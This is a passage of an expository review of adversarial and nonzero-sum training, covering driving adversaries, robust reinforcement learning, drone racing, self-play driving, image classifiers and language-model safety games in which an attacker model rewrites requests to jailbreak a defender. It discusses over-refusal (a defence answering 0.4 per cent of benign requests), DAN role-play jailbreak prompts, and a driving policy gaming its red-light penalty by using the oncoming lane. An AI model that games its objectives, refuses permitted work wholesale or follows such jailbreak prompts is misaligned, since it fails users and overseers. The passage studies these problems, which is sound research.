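2. Run $n$ copies of the simulation, each with its own adversary and the same protagonist. An episode lasts five minutes or until a crash.
3. In each copy, update the local adversary and compute an update for the shared protagonist.
4. Stop after 2,500 episodes in total across all copies.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden then tested each protagonist in ordinary highway traffic and against five new adversaries, each trained for 2,500 episodes. The last column shows crash counts averaged over those five adversaries. All the runs with adapting adversaries used the distillation loss.

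| Training | Mean headway in ordinary traffic | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes against new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| Fixed adversary, no distillation | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| 1 adapting adversary | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 adapting adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 adapting adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
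| 25 adapting adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 adapting adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

Without distillation, the protagonist never crashed because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the other car. This policy was robust but useless for following traffic. Distillation reduced the headway to 3.3 seconds, but the policy then crashed in almost every episode against new adversaries. It also crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic, where the original policy had never crashed.

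The distillation loss was supposed to protect ordinary driving. Those 55 crashes may have happened because the loss compares the two policies only in states that the protagonist meets during training. A single fixed adversary keeps producing similar states, and nothing keeps the network close to its original actions in other states. The designer could test this explanation by also applying the loss to recorded scenes of ordinary traffic.

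Letting the one adversary adapt restored ordinary driving, but the policy still crashed more often against new adversaries than the original did. It took five adapting adversaries to improve on the original, and 25 reduced crashes by 90 per cent compared with the original. With 50, crashes rose again. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden suggest this was because they kept the total number of episodes fixed, which left an average of 50 episodes per adversary instead of 100.

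The distillation loss therefore corrected the protagonist's excessive caution, but the protagonist became robust only when it trained against several adapting adversaries. No run combined adapting adversaries with $\lambda = 0$, so how much distillation contributed to the best policy is unknown. Without distillation, the protagonist would probably have fallen far behind the lead car again, since a longer headway always lowers the adversary's reward and nothing else would have rewarded the protagonist for keeping up. But a reward for keeping up might have worked as well as copying the original policy.

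The crash counts also need careful interpretation because they include the early episodes, when each new adversary was still learning. Against the policy trained with 25 adversaries, the first crash came after 1,146 episodes on average. The 78 crashes are about 6 per cent of the later episodes, and an adversary with more training might cause crashes more often. The five test adversaries also seem to have faced only one protagonist per setting, so another training run with 25 adversaries could have produced a better or worse policy.

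### A training loss as a payoff

The protagonist in *ARC* has no reward function of its own. Leaving out a small term that keeps the adversary's actions varied, the loss that the two players share is

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\log \pi(b \mid s)\, A(s,b).$$

Here $\pi(b\mid s)$ is the probability of the adversary's action $b$ in state $s$, or the probability density if the action is continuous. The advantage $A(s,b)$ is how much better the action turned out for the adversary than predicted. Lowering this loss makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

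The loss tells the adversary how to change its policy, but its value does not measure how much harm the policy does. In a constructed one-step example, the lead car earns 1 by braking and 0 by coasting, and it brakes with probability $q$. Its expected reward is $q$. The advantage of braking is $1-q$ and that of coasting is $-q$, so the average loss is

$$-q(1-q)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This loss is zero when $q$ is ½, and it approaches zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. An adversary that always brakes, one that never brakes and one that tosses a coin all have the same loss, although their rewards are 1, 0 and ½, so a protagonist that maximises the loss is not minimising harm.

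The loss can still push the protagonist in a useful direction. Standard training code treats the advantage as a fixed number when it computes an update, so the protagonist can affect the loss only through $\pi(b\mid s)$, which depends on its pedal action because the adversary observes it. The update moves the pedal towards positions that make the adversary less likely to repeat attacks that worked. However, the main reason to brake behind a braking car is to keep the two cars apart, and the update omits this physical effect. If the adversary ignored the pedal, as real drivers do because they don't see the pedals of the car behind them, its loss would not push the protagonist to brake, even a metre from the other car's bumper.

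If the code does let the update pass through the advantage, the protagonist can also affect the loss through the advantage's estimate of the adversary's future reward, which depends on the pedal. The protagonist can then choose pedal positions where this estimate is low, as a designer would want. But the update multiplies the estimate by $\log\pi(b\mid s)$, which becomes positive when the density rises above 1, as it can when the adversary's actions vary little. The update would then favour the positions that let the adversary do the most harm.

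Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden chose the shared loss because it needs no extra reward or labels for the protagonist and works with any pretrained network whose weights are accessible. The crash test partly supports this choice, since the new adversaries caused far fewer crashes and the crash count does not depend on the loss. The inequality at the start of this section also holds however the protagonist was trained, but only if the final adversaries are best responses. They evidently were not, because in the run with 25 adversaries their average reward settled at about 0.5 per step, which corresponds to a headway of 2 seconds, while new adversaries still caused crashes.

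A clearer design would give the protagonist the negative of the adversary's reward, subtract the distillation loss, and train it by ordinary reinforcement learning. The protagonist would then get credit for braking that keeps the cars apart. The experiment does not show whether this would reduce crashes further.

### Fixed weights and constraints

Whichever reward the designer chooses, the second objective needs a weight. If $\lambda$ is too small, the protagonist in *ARC* would fall back to a headway of many seconds, and if it is too large, the protagonist would remain the original policy, which crashed 800 times. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden report results for only one positive value of $\lambda$. Designers usually try several weights and keep the best, but they can also set a limit on what they will accept and let the training procedure adjust the weight.

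*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares the two approaches for policies whose observations may be slightly wrong. Earlier methods add a robustness penalty to the ordinary training loss, for instance when the policy chooses a different action because the observation changed slightly. Their $\lambda$ is the weight on robustness, whereas in *ARC* it is the weight on ordinary driving, so raising it has the opposite effect.

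In their version, the policy maximises its ordinary return on the condition that an attack can lower this return by at most a fraction $\eta$. After each batch of training data, the procedure updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \text{step size} \times (\text{estimated loss under attack} - \text{allowed loss})\big).$$

Suppose the allowed loss is 100 and the step size is 0.001. If the estimated loss is 300, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2, and if it is 50, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05. A designer could use the same rule for the following car, raising the weight on distillation whenever the average headway in ordinary traffic differed from 2 seconds by more than 0.1 seconds.

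The effect of a fixed weight can also change during training, because the returns grow as the policy improves while the penalty may not. Andam and colleagues therefore rescale the penalty's gradient to the same length as the return's before multiplying it by $\lambda$, so that a weight of 1 always gives the two gradients equal influence.

They trained policies on three simulated bodies and attacked them with three kinds of learned adversary, using 2,328 attackers for each method on each body. The table gives the average return under the most damaging kind of attack. SA-Reg is the penalty for changing actions when the observation changes. The table combines it with Radial and WocaR-RL, two other penalties based on worst-case estimates.

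| Penalty | Weight | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | fixed | 3796 | 1129 | 401 |
| SA-Reg | adjusted | 4802 | 1074 | 3866 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | fixed | 4614 | 1054 | 3977 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | adjusted | 3728 | 1487 | 4644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | fixed | 4397 | 1151 | 4444 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | adjusted | 4670 | 1157 | 1603 |

Adjusting the weight gave a higher score in six of the nine comparisons, though by only 6 points in one of them. The large loss in the bottom row came from a different constraint, which required the worst-case return to improve with every update. Andam and colleagues selected each reported policy for its performance under attack, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

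The designer still has to choose a number, since the limit $\eta$ replaces the weight. For Radial with SA-Reg on HalfCheetah, the return under one kind of attack was 888 with a limit of 10 per cent, 4,680 with 20 per cent, and 3,769 with 50 per cent. A limit is easier to interpret than a weight, but the finished policy's loss under attack can exceed it. With SA-Reg on Hopper, the limit was 20 per cent, yet the worst attacks reduced the return from 2,276 to 1,074, a drop of 53 per cent. The training procedure checks only an estimate of the loss under attack and leaves out some terms to avoid overly cautious updates.

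### Target sets

Another option is to keep the objectives separate and specify which combinations of scores are acceptable. In *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021), each episode produces one score per objective, and the designer chooses a target set of acceptable combinations. The agent tries to bring its average scores over many episodes into this set, whatever its opponent does. The idea goes back to Blackwell, who studied it in 1956 for repeated one-step games.

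In a zero-sum game with a single score, the minimax theorem ensures that an agent can guarantee any score it could reach if it knew the opponent's policy in advance. With several scores, this can fail. In a constructed example, two cars each choose to drive fast or slowly in every episode, and the car behind aims to drive fast as often as the lead car, so that the gap between them stays the same over time. If it knows that the lead car drives fast 30 per cent of the time, it can also drive fast 30 per cent of the time, but no single policy works for every lead car.

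The car behind can still reach the target on average by adapting. If it copies what the lead car did in the previous episode, the two totals never differ by more than one. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that an agent in a Markov game can approach a closed, convex target set on average if, for every opponent policy, it can meet the target when it knows that policy in advance.

Their method turns the several scores into a different zero-sum game for each episode. Suppose a designer accepts at most 1 crash per hundred drives and an average delay of at most 5 minutes:

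1. Find the acceptable point nearest to the averages so far. If the averages are 3 crashes and 9 minutes, that point is 1 crash and 5 minutes.
2. Use the differences as weights. Here they are 2 for crashes and 4 for delay. If the average delay had been 4 minutes, it would have had no weight at all.
3. Solve the zero-sum game with this weighted cost, using the current estimates of the transition probabilities and giving rarely tried actions the benefit of the doubt.
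4. Play one episode with the resulting policy, update the averages and estimates, and repeat.

The weights change as the agent falls behind on different objectives. They still depend on the units, so measuring the delay in seconds would make it dominate. If the target set is out of reach, the average scores still come within a distance $\delta$ of it, where $\delta$ is how far the set would have to expand to become reachable.

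This gives the protagonist several objectives without assuming anything about the adversary's, which is a stronger guarantee than the earlier one about equilibria. However, it holds only for an agent that keeps adapting. If a designer freezes the policy after training, as is usual in driving, the car that copied its rival instead drives fast a fixed share of the time, and most lead cars can keep it from meeting its objectives. The algorithms also need finitely many states and actions. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) extends the approach to continuous states with a policy and critic that learn together, but only for a single decision-maker.

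### Rewards that fade out

Some second objectives serve only to help the protagonist start learning. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies with two or four legs in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. At the end of each contest, the winner gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. A body that cannot yet stand almost never wins by accident, so it learned nothing from this reward alone.

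They therefore added an exploration reward at every step, for things like standing up and moving towards the goal, and gradually removed it. If $s_t$ is the exploration reward and $R$ is the result of the contest, which arrives at the last step $T$, the reward at step $t$ is

$$\alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\,R \;\text{ at the last step, and }\; \alpha\, s_t \;\text{ before it.}$$

The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily to zero over the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, the exploration reward no longer affects which strategies are best, though its early use may still affect which ones the agents find.

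To test whether fading the exploration reward mattered, Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept it throughout. They then had the two groups play each other over 800 games at several points in training. The agents whose exploration reward had faded won by a clear margin. The others often pursued part of the exploration reward at the expense of winning. Sumo wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and a goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet without defending the goal. *CompetEvo* (2024) later used the same kind of fading reward for contests between robots.

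Potential-based shaping, described earlier, can stay in place throughout training because it doesn't change the equilibria. An exploration reward can change them, so the designer has to phase it out. The distillation loss in *ARC* has to stay, since ordinary driving is one of the designer's actual goals.

Even after the exploration reward is gone, these contests are not zero-sum. If a sumo match is a draw, both wrestlers lose 1,000 points, so they share an interest in avoiding a draw. A goalkeeper who saves the ball gets 500 extra points for touching it and another 500 for still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

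The contests also produced some robustness to disturbances the agents had not encountered in training. In a simulated wind, an agent trained in sumo stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force tested, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. At the strongest force, the figures were 123 and 95. An agent trained alone to stand still would have been a fairer comparison, because sumo rewards holding one's ground and walking does not.

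### Racing rivals

Racing drivers also have a second objective, because the rules forbid some ways of winning. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained a program called Gran Turismo Sophy to race in a realistic video game. They rewarded it both for racing competitively and for following the sport's loosely defined rules of sportsmanship. It beat four of the world's best players in head-to-head competition.

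Drivers may touch during a race, but they may not gain an unfair advantage from it. In official competitions, a human referee judges which contacts break the rules. *Fast and daring wins the race*, an article about Sophy, explains why this judgement is hard to turn into a penalty. Too large a penalty for collisions makes the driver timid, and too small a penalty makes it dangerous. Sophy's training therefore penalises situations in which a referee would usually blame the driver, such as running into the car in front.

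Penalising only the driver at fault for a contact lets the protagonist hold its line. If every contact were penalised, a rival willing to bump the protagonist could force it to give way at each corner. But the designer has to define fault well enough for a program to measure it, and any error in the definition carries over into the game's rewards.

Drone racing offers an argument for fewer added objectives. Most earlier programs for racing drones earned a reward for progress,

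$$d_{t-1} - d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, replaced this with a reward based mainly on beating an opponent. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It pays for crashes and abrupt commands. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads all the way earns 110 points per lap before penalties, and one that follows all the way earns 30. Both gain from finishing, so Pasumarti and colleagues describe the game as general-sum, and the reward still includes progress in a coarse form.

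They trained policies with each kind of reward, both alone and against an opponent. The policy trained with the progress reward against an opponent also got points for overtaking. In 50 simulated races per pairing, on two tracks with and without obstacles, the policy trained with the new reward against an opponent won 91 per cent of its races on average.

That average overstates the method's advantage, because some opponents could not finish. On the tracks with obstacles, the drone trained alone for progress never completed a lap, even when it flew by itself. In the races without obstacles, which are a better test, the new policy won all 50 against that drone on one track and 42 of 50 on the other. Against the other two policies on the first track, it won only 62 and 66 per cent of its races.

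The progress reward probably fails near obstacles because of a problem of exploration: the drone has to accept a loss before it can discover the gain from flying around the obstacle. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty for moving away from the gate. But a drone that flies 2 metres away loses 2 points and earns them back when it returns, much as in potential-based shaping. A perfect learner would still fly around the obstacle, since crashing gives up all later progress. Fading out the progress reward, as in the sumo contests, might have helped, but Pasumarti and colleagues did not try this.

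Their comparison separates the effects of the reward and the opponent. With the new reward but no opponent, a drone completed 98 per cent of its runs on the easier track with obstacles and none on the harder one. With an opponent but the progress and overtaking rewards instead of the new one, it still failed around obstacles, so the full method needed both the new reward and the opponent.

Results with real drones were less clear, partly because there were only three races per pairing. The new policy was on average 0.43 metres per second slower than in simulation, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone for progress, and it crashed less. But the two had the same average win rate on the easier track. The new policy drew all three races against the policy trained with progress and overtaking rewards, which flew badly and lost to all the others. In two of those races, the new policy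 crashed while well ahead. It did worse against a weak opponent with unfamiliar behaviour than against a strong one, as in the robot contests where an adversary won by falling over.

### Driving without an adversary

A protagonist can also learn to cope with other drivers when none of them is trying to harm it. In self-play driving, the same policy controls every simulated car, and each car pursues its own reward. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most earlier self-play successes came in variants of zero-sum games, while driving is probably general-sum.

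In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, using no data from human drivers. The policy beat earlier methods on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Their simulator, Gigaflow, can produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

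The cars differ because each has different reward weights. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe their own version of this scheme in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Each car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. Its collision penalty grows with speed and has a random weight between 0 and 1. The penalties for leaving the road, crossing a red light and accelerating harshly also have random weights. Some drivers therefore put avoiding collisions ahead of almost everything else, while others largely ignore collisions. The policy takes the weights as an input, so after training the designer can select a careful driver by setting them all to their maximum.

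This traffic contains reckless drivers but no attackers. A driver that ignores collisions will sometimes cut in dangerously, but it has no reason to search for the protagonist's weak points. The figure of 17.5 years is an average over this kind of traffic, so it does not show how the protagonist would fare against a driver trained to cause crashes. Training a fresh adversary against the protagonist would be the natural way to check.

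Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the method on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On the standard test routes of CARLA, a driving simulator, their two models scored 30 and 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The model that was better at completing routes avoided vehicles and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow, but it lost many points for breaking traffic rules. It often ignored stop signs when no other car was near, because the second objective, as written into its reward, did not require it to stop. In about 16 per cent of the red-light violations the researchers examined, it avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

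It is also unclear how much the other learning cars contribute. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a policy trained in self-play scored 3.1 points higher on one driving benchmark than a similar policy trained as the only learning car, and 14.6 points higher than one that only imitated recorded driving. When the car ahead braked, the imitating policy ran into it, while the self-play policy slowed down and steered around it. This situation resembles the one in *ARC*, but the self-play policy learned its response without an adversary. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage from self-play over training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, even though the self-play policies received twice as many updates.

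Self-play can also produce drivers that interact well with copies of themselves but badly with people. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the policy for driving like a reference model trained on human traffic, much as the distillation loss rewards the following car for driving like its original policy. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an earlier method, which adds an imitation loss to self-play, keeps the policy from exploring beyond recorded demonstrations. This objection applies to the following car to some extent, since the original policy crashed in about a third of its episodes against new adversaries, and the distillation loss penalized every departure from that policy, including those that would have prevented a crash.

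## The same choice in training image classifiers and language models

In the driving experiments, a second objective represented something the designer wanted, such as milder disturbances or normal driving. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason for using a nonzero-sum game. When an adversary attacks an image classifier, the two compete only over whether the classifier's answer is right. Neither can train on that outcome directly, and a substitute objective that works for the classifier may not work for the adversary.

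### A stand-in for classification error

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class, such as cat, dog or lorry, and outputs the most probable one. The adversary alters the image slightly, for instance by changing each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person hardly notices the change, but it may cause the classifier to give a wrong answer. The game is zero-sum if the defender, which sets the classifier's weights, minimises the same error rate that the adversary maximises.

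Gradient-based training needs a score that changes gradually, but an answer is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the weights or the pixels usually doesn't change which. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the classifier gives the true class a probability of $p$. In standard adversarial training, the defender minimises this loss and the adversary maximises it, so the game is still zero-sum.

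Cross-entropy loss is a suitable stand-in for error when the defender minimizes it. An answer can be wrong only if the true class has a probability of at most ½, so every error has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A low enough average loss therefore means few errors. But a correct answer can also have a high loss, as a constructed example with three classes shows.

| | True class | Second class | Third class | Loss | Answer |
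|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
| Perturbation B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | wrong |

An adversary that maximises the loss chooses A, which does no harm. The defender then trains on A and may never train on B. The problem can be worse with more classes. In a similar example from Robey and colleagues, the true class is barely ahead of many equally likely wrong classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss is then about 6.9 even though the answer is right. If the true class is instead barely behind the only other likely class, the answer is wrong but the loss is only about 0.69.

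They give the adversary a different objective, the margin, which is the network's score for a wrong class minus its score for the true class. These are the scores before the network converts them into probabilities, so the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It is $\ln(0.30/0.40) = -0.29$ for A and $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ for B. A positive margin means that the answer is wrong, so the perturbation with the largest margin causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation does. Training then has two levels, with the adversary's problem inside the defender's:

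1. Take an image. For each wrong class, search for the perturbation that most increases that class's margin.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin of all.
3. Adjust the network to lower its cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image.
4. Repeat with other images.

The two objectives are no longer exact opposites, but the new game better approximates the original zero-sum game over errors. The change adds no goal, and the adversary still aims for the outcome the designer wants to prevent. Its success therefore measures the worst case if its search finds the largest margin.

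The standard game provides a loose bound on errors, so Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the standard method voids all guarantees. If the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can produce a wrong answer. In the example the highest loss is 0.92, so the bound can't rule out a wrong answer.

### Robust overfitting

In standard adversarial training, accuracy on new images under attack often peaks partway through and then falls as training continues. Designers usually deal with this problem, called robust overfitting, by saving the network at its peak. Robey and colleagues attribute it to the adversary's stand-in objective. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested each network with five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five, because a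 weaker attack overstates robustness. PGD is the standard training method, TRADES and MART are established variants, and BETA is the two-level method. BETA's search took 10 or 20 steps per class, and the other searches took 10.

| Training | No attack, saved network | Worst attack, saved network | Worst attack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
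| MART | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Robust overfitting almost disappeared with BETA. But if the designer saves the best network from training, the 10-step version of BETA gains less than 1 percentage point over PGD. BETA also searches nine times per image, once for each wrong class, while PGD searches once, so the extra searching might explain part of the result. Testing an adversary that made nine searches for the highest cross-entropy loss would have separated the effect of the extra searching from the effect of BETA's different objective.

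The margin also works well for testing trained classifiers. On nine published networks, a 30-step BETA attack came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that runs for 100 steps with five restarts. An older attack that also targets particular wrong classes did equally well in 30 steps, so the advantage probably comes from this targeting rather than from something specific to BETA. The most robust of the nine networks, from 2023, classified 70.7 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack.

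### Why refusing every request wins

Safety training for a language model can also be set up as a game. The attacker, itself a language model, rewrites requests to trick the defender into giving harmful help, and the defender tries not to give it. Suppose the defender gets a reward of 1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one, and the attacker gets the opposite. A defender that refuses every request is safe but useless, like the car that avoided crashes by staying hundreds of metres behind. It still gets the maximum reward whatever the attacker writes, so blanket refusal is optimal in this purely competitive game, even against a stronger attacker.

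Real training can come close to this. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing defence called LLM-LAT on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The defence nearly eliminated harmful replies, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

To prevent this, the designer has to include harmless requests in the game and penalize the defender for refusing them. The game can still be zero-sum, because the attacker can gain whatever reward the defender loses by refusing.

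### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues built such a game, called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, trying to disguise a harmful one or make a benign one look suspicious. The defender receives only the rewritten version. Each role reasons privately before it writes. A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

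The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmless, and another depending on whether it refuses when it should. If both amounts are 1, the defender receives the rewards below, and the attacker receives the negative of each.

| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the defender refuses everything, the attacker can keep the defender's payoff at 0 by sending only benign requests. A defender that can tell the two kinds of request apart gets 2 every time.

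Both roles also earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns one for keeping a harmful request harmful and a benign one benign, so that the defender keeps seeing both kinds. These rewards are not subtracted from the other player's reward, so the complete game is not exactly zero-sum. The attacker's extra rewards depend only on what it writes before the defender replies, so they do not affect the defender's best reply to any given request. The defender's format reward could matter, because a zero-sum attacker would also try to provoke formatting mistakes, but this difference disappears once the defender stops making them.

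Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the idealised zero-sum game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt and limit the defender's reward to −1. The defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would not be playing a best response.

The guarantee therefore relies on the defender being able to refuse every prompt. To connect the proof to their actual training, they treat the extra rewards as limits on the allowed policies, such as a rule that the defender must not refuse benign requests. They claim that the theorem still applies word for word, but this rule excludes the refuse-everything policy that the proof relies on. A repaired proof would have to assume that some other policy exists that is safe on every prompt and still answers benign requests, which is the kind of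 policy the training is supposed to find.

The training used 26,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. After each batch, reinforcement learning updated the model shared by both roles, with rewards scaled separately for each role. Supervised training also taught the model to imitate its own earlier answers to ordinary requests, much as the distillation loss in *ARC* kept the car close to its original driving.

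The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five trained models. The first two columns use disguised requests from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain training requests. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions, as judged by another model.

| Training | Harmful replies | Benign requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
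| Defender only, with imitation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Both roles, with imitation (full method) | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Both roles, no imitation | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Both roles, no imitation or private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Training the attacker as well as the defender made this model considerably safer, though it answered slightly fewer benign requests. The benefit was smaller for the 7B version of Qwen2.5, whose harmful replies fell from 56.6 to 48.9 per cent on WildJailbreak but did not fall on disguised requests from HarmBench, another test collection.

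The last two rows of the table suggest that private reasoning damages ordinary conversation, because the model kept its win rate when it played the game without it. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that optimising only for the game can cause this damage. However, removing private reasoning seriously damaged Llama 3.1 8B, which then answered only 52.8 per cent of the disguised benign requests, even though the refusal reward was still in place. Penalising refusals therefore does not reliably prevent excessive ones.

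Training against a changing defender also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When the defender was fixed, 86.3 per cent of the attacks used the same tactic, but when both roles learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The trained 14B defender was still weak against an attack that plans over several turns of conversation, which succeeded on 66 per cent of test goals, down from 76 per cent before training.

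### Separate models with swapped rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject the zero-sum game and use separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the defender for complying with benign requests and for deflecting harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject, whereas Self-RedTeam rewards a refusal.

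AdvGame's attacker earns the reward that the defender would have earned for the opposite kind of request, so it gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. Paulus and colleagues chose this because an attacker that received the negative of the defender's reward could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. They consider this way of winning too easy, and expect that training against such an attacker would leave the defender poorly prepared for real attacks.

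Constructed scores for a harmful request show what the swap changes.

| Reply | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much from gibberish as from harmful compliance, while the AdvGame attacker gains nothing from gibberish. In AdvGame the two players' scores add to 1 unless the reply is gibberish, so the game is strictly competitive if the defender always either deflects well or complies fully. This does not make it near-zero-sum in the technical sense, which concerns how the common part of the payoffs changes.

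A designer could discourage gibberish and keep the game zero-sum by giving the defender 1 for deflection, 0 for gibberish and −1 for harmful compliance. Self-RedTeam's rewards already have this order. On a harmful request, the defender earns 2 for refusing, −2 for complying, and 0 for gibberish if the classifier labels it as harmless and not a refusal. The objection therefore applies more to a zero-sum version of AdvGame than to Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam has a different weakness, because the same gibberish would earn the defender the full 2 points on a benign request.

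The swap also keeps part of the zero-sum guarantee. AdvGame's attacker is directly opposed to the designer on harmful compliance and needless deflection, so an equilibrium would still limit how often a new attacker could cause those two failures, though it would not limit gibberish. Training also penalizes each model for moving away from its original way of writing, which weakens the guarantee against attacks that do not resemble ordinary language.

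At each step of training, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways and the defender replies twice to each rewrite. A judge model rejects rewrites that change the meaning, then picks the better reply to each rewrite and the more successful rewrite. Training then makes each model more likely to produce the outputs the judge picked. The rewrites and replies come from moving averages of the two models, which change more slowly than the latest versions.

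Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has a single equilibrium because the defender's best reply to a prompt does not depend on the attacker's policy. But in their argument, the ideal defender knows the original request and whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewrite. If the same ambiguous prompt can come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each.

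### How the two designs compare

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, lower is better for harmful replies and higher is better for the other measures. Arena-Hard measures how well a model handles difficult general requests.

| Model and measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: harmful replies, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
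| Qwen: harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen: benign requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen: Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama: harmful replies, HarmBench | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama: harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama: benign requests answered | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama: Arena-Hard | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame was safer in all four of these comparisons and better at general requests. But the Llama version was still too cautious, failing to answer about 30 per cent of the benign requests in WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write benign requests that looked convincingly harmful, so the defender was trained on few of them.

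The two methods differ in much more than the attacker's reward, and results for partial versions of AdvGame on Qwen suggest that other differences matter more. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
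| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| Numerical scores with a different learning algorithm | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

In the third row, the attacker learned only to produce the right format, so it made no difference whether its reward for a successful attack was zero-sum. The defender still did far better than Self-RedTeam. Without moving averages, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, even though its rewards were still nonzero-sum. The version in the last row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, and most of its advantage is on WildJailbreak. None of these versions directly tests the effect of a zero-sum reward, because none gives AdvGame's attacker the exact negative of the defender's reward.

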